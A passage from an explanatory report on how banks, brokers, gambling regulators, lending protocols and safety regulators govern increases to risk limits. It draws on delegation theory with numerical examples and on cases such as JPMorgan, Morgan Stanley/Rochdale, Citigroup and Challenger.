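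| 70–80% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 80–90% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 90–100% | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Over 100% (a breach) | 6.4 | 2.7 |

When use was below 70% of the limit, banks tightened limits more often than they loosened them, at about 2.0% against 1.2% a month. When use was near or above the limit, they loosened more often. Banks were about as likely to loosen a limit just before a breach as just after one, so anyone who looks only at changes after breaches will miss much of the loosening. Tightening also became more common when use was high, which suggests that managers reconsidered limits more often then and didn't always conclude that they needed more room.

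Eder and colleagues estimate that most breaches did not lead to a new limit. They conclude that most led to remediation instead, such as stricter lending standards, but their estimates don't show this. A bank can also leave a limit unchanged and do nothing to reduce the risk, as JPMorgan did for months with its credit-spread limit. Such neglect is less likely at the card lenders, whose risk staff had to approve changes to limits and check the remediation plans.

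The study cannot separate justified loosening from unjustified loosening. Suppose a bank limits borrowers with poor credit to 10% of its card balances, then raises the limit to 12% when their share reaches 11%. The bank may have found that these borrowers repay better than it expected, or its managers may want to meet a growth target. The limit, the reading and the date are the same in both cases. A limit set too low will also tend to produce more breaches and increases, even at a well-run bank. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need the reasons managers gave, the objections of the risk staff and the later losses on the extra lending.

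The study is evidence that banks sometimes loosen limits under pressure from breaches, but it doesn't show that they do so to let someone win back a loss. The breaches it covers aren't trading losses. Some card measures track losses on loans, but those losses come from borrowers who failed to repay, not from traders.

It also counts changes to limits but not to models. If one of these banks had ended a breach by changing its model, as JPMorgan did, the data would show lower use of an unchanged limit. The true rate of loosening could therefore be higher than estimated.

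### Should a breach force a sale?

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted banks to treat breaches much more strictly, by requiring whoever receives notice of a breach to investigate its cause and by cutting the position to end the breach within a few days, without raising the limit. It also wanted regulators to be extremely sceptical of models that produce much lower figures and to demand proof that the figures are accurate. The OCC had received routine notices of the January breaches and of the new model but asked no questions at the time.

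JPMorgan's own reforms relied more on information. It gave the office 260 limits and required staff to tell senior managers, including the chief executive, about any breach that exceeded 30% or lasted three days. The subcommittee doubted that this would help, since the office had ignored breaches when it had only five kinds of limit to watch, and Dimon had known about the VaR breach in January. The objection is a good one, because more reports are useful only if someone is required to act on them.

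A forced sale would have had to happen early. In January the trader in charge estimated that actively shrinking the portfolio could cost $590 million, a large sum when nobody knew what not doing so would cost. By April the office's position in a single credit index was $82 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading in that index, so the office could no longer sell it within a few days.

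The rule would also work badly for card lending. Eder and colleagues' estimates imply that a card measure in breach was more likely than not to still be in breach a month later, because card portfolios change slowly. A ban on raising limits would also block increases that a bank makes for good reasons.

Requiring proof that a new model works before the bank uses it is easier to accept, because the bank can still change its limit openly. The bank would keep using the old model until it had tested the new one, and anyone who wanted to take more risk in the meantime would have to ask for a higher limit. If the old model overstated the risk, the bank would turn away some profitable business while it waited. In January 2012 the lost profit would have been small compared with the losses that followed, but a bank with a sound new model would lose business too.

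## How much freedom to give the risk taker, and when to impose a delay

The risk taker at a bank often knows better than anyone what his limit should be, but he tends to want a higher one. If the bank granted every request for an increase, it would have no real limit, but refusing them all would mean turning down good requests. The bank therefore has to decide how much say to give the risk taker.

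Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the economic theory of this problem to Bengt Holmström, who introduced it in 1977. In this theory, an overseer has to leave a decision to someone with better information but different preferences. She can't pay him to choose as she would, so she can only decide which choices to allow. For risk limits, this means she sets a range within which he may move the limit without new approval.

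### The best cap

Suppose the right limit for a desk, *s*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the risk taker knows it. If the limit is set at *x*, the overseer's loss is the squared error, (*x* − *s*)². The risk taker wants the limit to be *s* + *b*, where *b* is his bias towards risk, and his loss is (*x* − *s* − *b*)². With *b* = 0.2, he would choose a limit of 0.5 when 0.3 is right.

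An overseer who allows no freedom does best with a fixed limit of 0.5, which has an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If she allows complete freedom, the risk taker always sets the limit 0.2 too high, and the loss is 0.2², or 0.040. So the biased risk taker does better than a fixed limit here, because his information reduces the loss by more than his bias adds to it.

She can do better still with a cap, *c*. When *s* is below *c* − *b*, the risk taker gets the limit he wants, at a cost of *b*². When *s* is higher, he chooses the cap, at a cost of (*c* − *s*)². Averaging over all values of *s* gives

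expected cost = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3.

The derivative with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. This is the best cap for any *b* below one half. With *b* = 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.029.

With this cap, the risk taker chooses freely 60% of the time and hits the cap whenever *s* is above 0.6. The right limit in those cases averages 0.8, so the cap is the best fixed limit for them.

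Part of the gain comes from ruling out choices that nothing could justify. With complete freedom, the risk taker sometimes asks for a limit above 1, although *s* is never above 1. A cap of 1 stops this and lowers the loss from 0.040 to about 0.035. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, make the same argument about people tempted to spend too much, and show that the best rule also forbids some choices that would sometimes be justified. Here, lowering the cap from 1 to 0.8 makes the limit too low in one case in five but corrects larger errors in other cases.

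Leaving a gap in the middle of the range doesn't help in this model. If the overseer forbids limits between 0.3 and 0.5, half of the risk takers who would have chosen a limit in that gap move down to 0.3 and the other half move up to 0.5. Their limits are still 0.2 too high on average, but the errors vary more, so the expected loss rises from 0.0293 to 0.0300.

Asking the risk taker for his view and promising a set response to each answer would not help either. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, credit Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, with proving that no such scheme beats the best set of choices. This makes sense because a risk taker who knows the response to each answer is in effect choosing from a list of limits.

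Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed in *Optimal delegation* that a range without gaps is also best under more general assumptions if the two sides' preferences are close enough. Amador and colleagues found a precise condition for their own problem, which is that extreme needs must not become rare too quickly. If the tempted person gives the future 80% of its proper weight, the probability density may fall by at most 6% for each 1% increase in the need to spend. Where it falls faster, a rule that leaves out some intermediate choices does better than a simple limit.

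### When losses strengthen the motive

A loss can make a trader want to take more risk, for example to recover the lost money. Suppose a loss raises *b* from 0.2 to 0.4. The table compares the expected cost of four rules before and after this change.

| Rule | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete freedom | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| Fixed limit of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

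The cap of 0.8 was the best rule before the loss, but it now does worse than allowing no freedom, and the best cap is 0.6. The risk taker should therefore have less freedom when the motive to loosen the limit grows. Amador and colleagues similarly conclude that the stronger a person's temptation to spend, the higher the minimum they should have to save. Once *b* reaches one half, the risk taker always wants a limit of at least 0.5, so the best rule allows only one limit.

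Narrowing the range is only modestly better than a fixed limit, though, because at *b* = 0.4 the risk taker hits the cap of 0.6 in 80% of cases anyway. A firm that finds a moving cap hard to administer could instead suspend the desk's discretion for a while after a large loss and give up little.

The overseer should decide on the narrower range in advance. For instance, a rule might lower the cap to 0.6 for a month after a 5% drawdown. If she waits until after the loss, she has to negotiate the cut when the risk taker most wants freedom.

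A loss can also change the right limit. If new market conditions mean *s* could be as high as 1.2, the best cap with *b* = 0.4 is 1.2 − 0.4, which is 0.8 again, so the overseer should leave the cap alone even though the risk taker has become more biased. Laussel and Long (2019) find a similar effect in a model of voters and politicians, where greater uncertainty about the state of the world widens the best range. But if the loss shows that the desk's model understated its risk, the right limit is probably lower than everyone thought, and the cap should fall by more.

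### An overseer who doesn't know the bias

Nobody can look up a trader's *b*, and the experiments on losses show how much it can vary with circumstances. But the overseer doesn't need to know it exactly. If *b* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the best single cap is about 0.68, with an average cost of 0.055. Knowing *b* every time and adjusting the cap to match would reduce the average cost only to 0.052.

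According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, she should set the same cap for every risk taker if large errors are bad enough for her compared with small ones. In that case, it isn't worth offering different terms to different risk takers in the hope that their choices reveal their bias.

The risk taker might also be too cautious, as many people are after a loss. If he is equally likely to want 0.2 too much or 0.2 too little, the best rule in this model has a floor of 0.2 as well as a cap of 0.8. Laussel and Long also recommend both a floor and a cap when the politician's preferences are private. A floor would stop a nervous manager from cutting a trader's limit so far that ordinary business breaches it. It would not force the trader to take risk, since he needn't use the whole limit.

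### A risk taker who knows less than he claims

The case for discretion depends heavily on the risk taker being able to see *s*. If he knows no more than the overseer, he guesses that *s* is 0.5 and chooses 0.7, which the cap of 0.8 allows. The expected cost is then 0.123, compared with 0.083 for the fixed limit. With that cap and *b* = 0.2, discretion beats a fixed limit only if he knows the right limit at least 43% of the time. The Chicago traders who took more risk after a losing morning would probably have failed this test, since their trades moved prices only briefly.

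The risk taker may also have to work to learn *s*, as in Ball and Gao's model. Freedom gives him a reason to make the effort, because information is of little use to someone who can't act on it. The best range may then have a gap around the choice he would make without that effort. In the example above, the overseer might rule out limits close to 0.7, so that a risk taker who hasn't studied the market must settle for a limit he likes less.

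Oddly, this means that under some conditions the overseer prefers a slightly biased risk taker to an unbiased one. The gap makes ignorance worse for the biased risk taker and does the overseer little harm, because it removes a choice she didn't want him to make. With an unbiased risk taker, she would have to rule out her own favourite choice too. The result holds only for a small bias, so it gives no reason to relax after a loss.

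If the overseer can see *s* herself, she can set the right limit directly. State-based alarms in industrial plants come close to this, since the control system can usually detect whether a pump is running. When there are only a few possible states, a short list of approved limits can work better than a range. If the right limit is always either 0 or 1, the overseer can allow just those two values. A risk taker with *b* = 0.2 picks the right one every time, because 0.2 is closer to 0 than to 1. Anesi and Seidmann show more generally that with finitely many states, the overseer may need to exclude intermediate choices to stop the risk taker from compromising. As the number of states grows, the best rule approaches Holmström's.

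### An overseer with a bias of her own

At JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the person who approved changes to the office's VaR limit was also the traders' boss. Suppose the bank wants *s*, the risk taker wants *s* + 0.2 and the overseer wants *s* + 0.1, perhaps because part of her bonus depends on the desk's profit. She then prefers a cap of 1.0, while the best cap for the bank is 0.8. Under her cap the bank's loss is 0.035, and it gets only half the benefit that a cap of 0.8 would give.

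An overseer who is too cautious can do even more damage. If she is blamed for losses but gets no credit for profits, and so wants *s* − 0.1, she sets the cap at 0.6. The bank then loses 0.040, the same as with no cap. Making the overseer independent of the desk therefore removes one source of error but may add another, so the bank has to consider how it judges and pays its risk staff as well as whom they report to.

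### What a delay adds

A cap restricts how far the risk taker can raise the limit, while a waiting period restricts how soon. A waiting period is useful if *b* is high today and will be lower tomorrow.

Suppose a desk's limit is 0.5. The risk taker may lower it at once, and he may raise it to at most 0.8. The limit he chooses then stays in place for the rest of a ten-day period. The table compares the total expected costs over the ten days under a rule that lets him raise the limit immediately and one that makes him wait a day and then choose again.

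| Risk taker's bias | No wait | One-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 0.293 | 0.320 |
| 0.4 on the first day, then 0.2 | 0.880 | 0.343 |
| 0.4 throughout | 0.880 | 0.871 |

The delay does little harm when the bias is steady at 0.2, and it helps a great deal when a strong wish for risk passes within the day. It makes almost no difference when the bias stays high. For example, a trader who will lose his job unless he finishes the year in profit will want the higher limit just as much tomorrow.

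Most of the saving in the middle row comes from the assumption that a raised limit stays up. If the risk taker lowered it himself on the second day, the wait would save only 0.009, less than the 0.027 it loses when the bias is steady. Delay is therefore most useful for changes that people can't reverse or tend to leave in place, as Citigroup did with its higher price threshold.

A delay can also do much more harm in some cases than it does on average. If the right limit is 1, holding the risk taker at 0.5 for a day produces a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.04 at the cap of 0.8. And if the reason for the higher limit lasts only a day, a one-day wait amounts to a refusal. An exception for urgent cases could address this, but a trader who wants to win back his losses will also claim urgency. Someone else then has to judge the claim, which takes time and brings back the problem of the overseer's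 own bias. Reductions in the limit don't raise this problem and can take effect at once.

Delay also resembles another device from the theory, attaching a nuisance to certain choices. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that the best contract can include pointless paperwork for some actions. Suppose the risk taker, with *b* = 0.2, may have a limit of 0.6 freely but must fill in forms to get 0.8. The higher limit is worth 0.20 to him when *s* is 1, but only 0.08 when *s* is 0.7. If the effort of the forms is a loss of 0.10 to him, he would request the higher limit when *s* is 1 but not when it is 0.7.

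Requiring paperwork doesn't separate good reasons from strong wishes. A risk taker with *s* = 0.6 and a bias of 0.4 wants a limit of 1, as does one with *s* = 0.8 and a bias of 0.2, and both would accept the same amount of paperwork. A delay can separate them if the extra bias fades while the reason remains.

### Waiting periods for gamblers

Gamblers who limit their own spending are both the overseer and the risk taker. In the model of Amador and colleagues, a person's earlier self is the overseer and the later, tempted self is the risk taker. The later self knows things the earlier one didn't, such as an unexpected bill, so the earlier self shouldn't remove every choice.

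Under British rules, customers of gambling sites can set such limits, and only increases are delayed. An operator may raise a customer's limit only if the customer requests it and then confirms the request after a cooling-off period of at least 24 hours. It must apply a reduction immediately unless a technical failure prevents this. The Gambling Commission published this wording in its response to its *Autumn 2023 consultation*, and it came into force on 31 October 2025. Operators previously had to take only "all reasonable steps" to follow the procedure for increases, according to the law blog MediaWrites.

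The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* gives the text that applies from 30 September 2026. It leaves the waiting rule unchanged and mainly revises the definition of a deposit limit. The Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) explains that the change was planned for 30 June, but operators were given until the end of September to finish the technical work.

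Some respondents to the consultation had noticed a way around the wait. A customer could replace a limit of £100 a week with one of £100 a day, which permits up to £700 a week. The Gambling Commission answered that operators must treat such a switch, or the removal of a limit, as an increase. The Commission thus considered how much the customer may spend as well as the number in the limit. The stricter limit still applies during the wait.

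The new definition of "deposit limit" addresses limits that loosen without the customer having to ask or wait. Suppose a customer with a limit of £200 a month deposits £100 and later withdraws £50. She may deposit another £100 under a gross limit, which counts only deposits, but another £150 under a net limit, which subtracts withdrawals. Operators must now offer gross limits and may call only those "deposit limits", though they can still offer net limits under another name.

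Customers may not understand either kind well. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring consumer journeys using deposit limits* (2025) describes a June 2024 survey that tested 1,019 British gamblers on this example. Only 46% of those asked about the gross limit and 43% of those asked about the net limit answered correctly.

### Is 24 hours long enough?

Some respondents wanted a longer wait. The Commission replied that 24 hours leaves enough time to reflect, and that a much longer period might lead customers to remove their limits or never set any. These limits are voluntary, so a longer wait could protect fewer people.

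A little evidence supports this concern. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested commitment devices in a deposit-limit tool with customers of the bookmaker bet365. Fewer customers set limits when the tool included these devices, although those who did may have set lower ones (*Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools*, 2021). But the devices gave customers more to read and asked them to think about their motives, rather than making them wait. Fewer than 4% of customers in the trial set a limit at all, and BIT warns that those who did are unlikely to be typical.

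The concern applies much less to a trading desk, because a trader can't opt out of the bank's limits. A bank could therefore impose a longer wait without traders dropping out. But a trader who has to wait might miss the chance to hedge a position, whereas a gambler who has to wait a day to deposit more money rarely misses anything important.

### What customers do while they wait

No published study seems to show how many customers drop their request during the 24-hour delay. The research so far covers how many people use limits, how often the limits stop them, and whether people later change those limits.

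Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury (2021), in *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use by Australian Online Gambling*, examined a year of account records for 39,853 customers of six Australian betting sites. About 16% used a deposit limit, and many of them later changed it, typically by raising or removing it. Heirene and colleagues conclude that sites should make it slower and harder to raise a limit. But some customers who loosened their limits may have set the first one too low, and the records don't show how many would have changed their minds during a wait.

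Limits seem to stop people often enough for the wait to matter. In surveys reported by Gambling Research Australia (2022), between 26% and 44% of bettors with deposit limits said their limit had stopped them at least once a week. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show whether bettors who hit the limit asked for a higher one, stopped for the day or went to another site. In Britain, too, a customer with a second account elsewhere can keep gambling there during the wait, because the rules require limits to apply only to an individual account.

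Because British customers have to confirm an increase in their limit, operators could count the requests that lapse. A high number would be encouraging but hard to interpret, since some customers will have forgotten to confirm and others will have gone to another operator. The need to confirm may also matter more than the wait, because a customer who does nothing keeps the old limit. To separate the two effects, an operator could randomly assign customers to different waiting times of at least 24 hours, with the same confirmation step at the end. It could then compare how much each group deposits and loses over the following months.

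## Independent approval and automatic reversal in trading

Waiting periods suit trading less well than gambling because a broker's customer may need a higher limit within minutes. Trading rules therefore rely mainly on having someone other than the risk taker approve the increase and on returning the limit to its earlier value afterwards.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Investors trade on a US stock exchange through a member broker, which is responsible for every order sent under its identifier. By 2010, some brokers let customers with fast trading software use that identifier without checking their orders, a practice called naked access. The SEC (2010) illustrated the danger with an example of faulty software that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the orders would total $720 million.

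The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) ended naked access, in which customers' orders reached an exchange without passing through their broker's risk checks. Brokers must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for their own trading in advance. Their systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed a threshold before it reaches the exchange. They must also catch likely mistakes, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2.

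The rule leaves the level of the thresholds to the broker, but the SEC expects the broker to base them on the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, document the decision, and adjust them when they no longer fit. At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. A chief executive can't check every threshold personally, so the reliability of the certification depends on the quality of the review.

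Brokers also have some freedom in how they measure a customer's exposure. They must count orders when the customer enters them, before knowing which will result in trades. But some trading strategies involve canceling most orders, so a broker may use a model to count orders that probably won't result in trades at less than their full value. If the model counts these orders at half their value, a customer with a $200 million threshold can enter $400 million of them. If someone changes the model to count a quarter, the customer can enter $800 million, even though the threshold hasn't changed. The SEC tells brokers to keep checking such models for accuracy. A broker that requires approval to raise a threshold should also require it to reduce the share of an order's value that the model counts.

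### Who may change a threshold

The broker must keep its controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Only its own staff may adjust a customer's credit threshold during the day. It may buy risk software from a company independent of the customer, but it can't hand over the power to change the settings. The SEC reasoned that a customer with this power would be "policing itself".

The rule has one exception, for customers that are brokers themselves. Under a written contract, they can take over some regulatory checks, such as whether an investment suits the final investor, if they know that investor better. The exception doesn't cover credit and capital thresholds.

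A broker may include checks offered by exchanges in its arrangements. But some brokers let an exchange or another trading venue set the financial thresholds for their orders and took no part in the decision, according to *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

A trading venue is a poor choice to control a customer's limit, even though it isn't the risk taker. It doesn't see the customer's activity elsewhere, and the broker bears the loss if the customer can't pay. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a total limit of $1 million and access to five venues. The broker may allow $200,000 at each, but it may not use unused room at one venue as a reason to raise the limit at another. If each venue set its own limit of $1 million, the customer could run up $5 million without anyone raising a limit. FINRA also criticises firms that rely on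 several separate control systems without looking at the total.

Exclusive control determines which firm may change a threshold, but the broker still has to decide who inside the firm may do it. When the broker trades for itself, the person taking the risk is on its own staff. Even when it trades for customers, the desk that handles their orders has a reason to want them to go through.

### One request from start to finish

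Suppose a pension fund may enter orders worth up to $200 million a day through its broker. By 11 a.m. it has used $190 million and wants to buy another $50 million of shares because the index it follows has changed. The broker's system will reject the order, so the trader who looks after the fund asks for a limit of $240 million until the market closes at 4 p.m. and gives the index change as the reason.

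A risk officer who doesn't answer to the trader makes the decision. She can look up the index change, the fund's assets and its past orders without asking him. She approves a limit of $240 million and enters it herself, because the trader has no access to that setting. The system records both limits, the reason, the time and her name. At 4 p.m. it restores the $200 million limit, and the next morning a colleague checks that it did.

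| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The trader states a reason, an amount and an end time | An open-ended increase, larger than the trade requires |
| The risk officer approves the change before it takes effect | A desk that raises its own limit |
| The system records the change | Repeated increases that nobody notices or can explain |
| The system restores the old limit | A temporary increase that becomes permanent through neglect |
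| A colleague checks the reversal | A software fault that leaves the higher limit in place |

FINRA faults firms for inadequate procedures for requiring approval before a threshold change, documenting the justification, or ensuring that temporary changes reverted. It also lists good practices, including regular reviews of the software that reverses threshold increases and training for traders on how to request an increase. FINRA doesn't say how many firms fell short or whether any lost money as a result.

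Automatic reversal can fail when a limit is raised more than once. If the fund gets a second increase at 2 p.m., to $260 million, the system must keep $200 million as the value to restore. Software that undoes only the latest change would leave the limit at $240 million.

An increase in a position limit is harder to reverse than an increase in a daily order limit, because the order count restarts from zero each morning. If a desk with a VaR limit of $10 million gets a temporary increase to $12 million and uses all of it, the desk will be in breach when the limit drops back. The approval should therefore specify how the desk will get back under $10 million. Restoring the old limit also achieves little if the way risk is measured has changed in the meantime, as it had when JPMorgan's temporary increase ended in 2012.

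### Overrides under European rules

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which Britain has kept in its own law, are more specific about who may let a blocked order through. A firm's systems must automatically block or cancel orders that would compromise its risk thresholds. If the firm still wants to send such an order, its risk management function must verify the request and a designated individual must authorise it. The firm may do this only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade.

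This is a waiver, and it covers only the $50 million order. If the broker instead raised the pension fund's limit to a round $300 million, the fund would have another $60 million to use on orders that nobody has examined. A waiver also ends with the trade, so nobody has to remember to reverse it. Waivers take more work, though, since a customer with twenty large orders may need twenty of them.

This wording does not require the designated individual to be independent of the desk. If the firm picks the head of trading, the only independent check is the risk function's verification. The provision also applies to orders that the firm's controls have blocked. A firm could avoid asking for waivers by setting a higher threshold, so it needs an equally strict procedure for setting thresholds.

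Trading venues have limits too, so a large order may need permission from both the firm and the venue. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, the British version of the rule for venues, lets a member ask a venue to authorise orders above the venue's limits. The conditions are similar to those for firms, except that one permission can cover a set of orders.

For customers who send orders through a firm's systems, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) resembles the American rule. The firm must derive each customer's order limits from its own credit and risk limits for that customer, which it bases on its own investigation and periodic reviews. In the United States the chief executive certifies the annual check, but under the FCA's *Article 9 Annual self-assessment and validation* the risk management function must write the validation report. This makes the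 people who assess the controls less likely to be the people the controls restrict.

### A limit raised twice in one day

On 25 October 2012 a trader at Rochdale Securities, a broker that reached the market through Morgan Stanley, began ordering Apple shares. Rochdale had a daily limit of $200 million with Morgan Stanley. According to the SEC's order, Morgan Stanley raised the limit that day to $500 million and then to $750 million. According to the SEC's press release, Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk raised the limit to execute the Apple orders, which totaled about $525 million.

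The desk did not do the checks needed to justify the increases, and the firm's written procedures gave staff no reasonable guidance on when to grant them. Morgan Stanley paid $4 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The Rochdale trader pleaded guilty to related criminal charges, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley to Pay $4 Million in SEC Market Access Case*.

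The threshold was in place, and Morgan Stanley, not Rochdale, controlled it. The failure was in the decision to raise it, which the desk handling the orders made itself. The size of the increases is also hard to defend, because only about $25 million of the orders required a limit above $500 million, but the desk added $250 million.

An independent reviewer could have checked the order without guessing the trader's intentions. She could have asked how often Rochdale had placed an order anywhere near this large for a single stock, and whether Rochdale could pay if its customer did not. She could also have called somebody else at the firm. Automatic reversal at the end of the day would have come too late, because Morgan Stanley had already bought the shares by then.

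### When the trader can approve his own order

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader entered a $444 billion order by mistake and overrode about 650 soft warnings. Nobody raised a limit that day, but the trader who took the risk also decided whether to proceed.

The trader checked the order first. According to the FCA, the field meant to show its value relied on an outside price feed, which was down that morning. The system used a price of −1 instead of $7,684.40, so the field showed −58 million. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. The missing data also kept the soft limit on the value of the whole basket from working, and its warning showed only that the value could not be found. A last confirmation box then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

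The staff who were supposed to watch the orders did no better. A desk covering for colleagues on leave received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not pass them on. Another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade.

The PRA reports that in August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate in this order system and others. FINRA recommends monitoring overrides by having staff write down why they released an order and having a supervisor review the reasons later. Such reviews could not have stopped the order of May 2022, but they might have shown how readily traders clicked through the warnings, which would have been a good argument for more hard limits.

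After the accident, Citigroup put a hard limit of $4 billion on the value of a basket, the level its New York desk already used. A risk officer would be very unlikely to let a $444 billion order past it. But an order for $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended, would still pass that particular check without anyone's permission. Only orders above the limit need independent approval, so if the limit is high, most mistakes never reach an approver.

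The PRA also describes unapproved changes elsewhere in the firm. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a limit in the system that automatically quotes prices to clients, and at least 31 of these raised the limit. The firm's policy required approval from a risk and compliance council, but the traders did not know this, and the software evidently let them make the changes anyway. If the software had required an approver to confirm each change, the traders would have learned of the policy on their first attempt. According to an internal document, inappropriate changes could lead to wrong prices and losses, but the PRA doesn't link any particular loss to these changes.

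The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Both fines covered several years of failings in the firm's controls as well as the events of that morning.

### Does approval become routine?

A common objection to independent approval is that the approver soon says yes to everything. Citigroup's 985 changes amount to more than three per trading day, and a council that had to approve them all would probably have stopped reading them. Requiring approval only for changes that loosen a limit would have left the council time to ask questions. If the 31 increases were the only such changes, it would have reviewed about two a month.

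There is some evidence that people stop reading what they see too often. In November 2020 a Citigroup trader closed a warning about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The trader explained that traders often got this warning because of problems with market data. This time the warning was correct, because a software update had put price limits on orders that should not have had them. The loss was minor. A risk officer who sees the same kind of request every day may well react the same way, though approving somebody else's request is a different task from dismissing a warning about one's own orders.

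Formal independence did not guarantee a useful review at Citigroup either. Each year the business had to justify the thresholds in its electronic trading systems, and a separate risk team was supposed to challenge its reasons. In 2022 outside reviewers found that there was not always evidence of these challenges. The business's own review had also missed an error in how the firm had recorded one threshold. Where records were missing, the risk team may still have questioned the business, but the firm could not show that it had.

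A high approval rate is weak evidence that a risk officer is rubber-stamping requests, because traders may not send requests they expect the officer to refuse. A firm could test the officer by occasionally submitting a request that should be refused. FINRA already recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger when they should, and firms could include approvers in the same test.

Another objection is that the approver has to rely on what the trader tells her. This is true of many reasons for taking a position. If a trader says a share price will recover, she can't show that he is wrong. But she can ask what the firm would lose if he were, and whether it could afford the loss. In Rochdale's case the important facts were its finances and past trading, and Morgan Stanley was supposed to know about both.

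Independent approval works only if the approver has other information to use. At Citigroup, missing market data caused both the value field and the basket warning to fail. A second person looking at the same field would have seen the same −58 million. FINRA suggests that firms choose reference data that lets them substitute one price for another, such as the previous day's close for the last sale. With a second source of prices, the value field could have shown that the basket was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who didn't already expect to see 58 million might also have noticed the correct figures elsewhere on the screen.

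These objections apply less to automatic reversal because it needs no judgement on the day. Renewals can still become routine. If Citigroup's higher price threshold of March 2020 had expired every month, the desk might have renewed it 25 times, but someone would have had to ask each time. On this evidence, I expect automatic reversal to be more dependable than prior approval against neglect, and prior approval to be the only one that helps when the damage takes less than a day.

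### Fixed steps in lending protocols

Some automated lenders replace the approver with limits on each change. A lending protocol is software on a blockchain that lends users' deposits to borrowers who post other crypto-assets as collateral. Its parameters include how much of each asset it accepts and how much a borrower may owe against that asset. Votes by token holders can be slow, so a protocol may let appointed managers or risk software change certain parameters without a vote. The code then limits the size of each change and enforces a minimum delay between changes.

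Suppose the managers may raise a $100 million cap on an asset by up to 20% every three days. One careless change can add no more than $20 million. But after ten changes, which take less than a month, the cap can reach

100 × 1.2^10 ≈ $619 million.

Every step was within the rules, and nobody outside the group of managers approved any of them. A step limit slows the loosening, which helps only if somebody is watching and can intervene. To stop the drift, the protocol also needs an outer bound, say $150 million, that only a vote can change.

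The same steps can delay a necessary cut. If the managers may lower the cap by at most 20% at a time, getting from $100 million to below $25 million takes seven changes, and with three days between changes, the last comes 18 days after the first. The protocol would be safer if the 20% limit and the three-day wait applied only to increases.

A fixed limit on the size of a change can also cause an error when two parameters have to change together. For example, a protocol might guard against false prices for a steadily appreciating token by capping the price it accepts at a reference price plus 10% for each year since the reference date. If the reference price is $1.00 and a year old, the cap is $1.10. The true price is $1.08, so the risk software submits an update that sets the reference to $1.08 with today's date. The code limits the price change to 3% but doesn't limit the date change, so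 the reference becomes $1.03 as of today. The cap also falls to $1.03, which is below the true price.

A borrower has posted 100 of these tokens, worth $108, as collateral and owes $100. The protocol sells a borrower's collateral when the debt exceeds 95% of the collateral's value. The debt is actually 92.6% of that value, but the protocol now values the tokens at $103 and calculates 97.1%, so it sells them. The borrower has done nothing wrong, and the market price hasn't moved. The code should have rejected the whole update as soon as it could not carry out one half of it.

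## Changes approved in advance in safety regulation

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA first found heat damage in these joints in 1981, and over the next four years it accepted more and more of it, one flight at a time. A regulator can prevent this kind of drift by deciding in advance which changes an operator may make alone. US law does this in different ways for nuclear plants, chemical plants and medical devices.

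### How NASA came to accept the damage

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup. NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not expect hot gas to touch either ring, so the limit on damage was in effect zero. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how that limit changed.

| Flight or test | What engineers found | What NASA did |
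|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Left it out of the review for the next flight |
| Tests in 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the first one failed | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable back-up, then waived the requirement for one |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints | Accepted damage of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had got past the first ring in several joints | Judged the condition acceptable for the next flight |
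| April 1985 | One ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and gas had damaged the ring behind it | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The figure of 0.090 inches was the calculated maximum damage. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA had a margin of 0.005 inches. The ring from April 1985 lost almost twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal, but the first ring in April 1985 did not.

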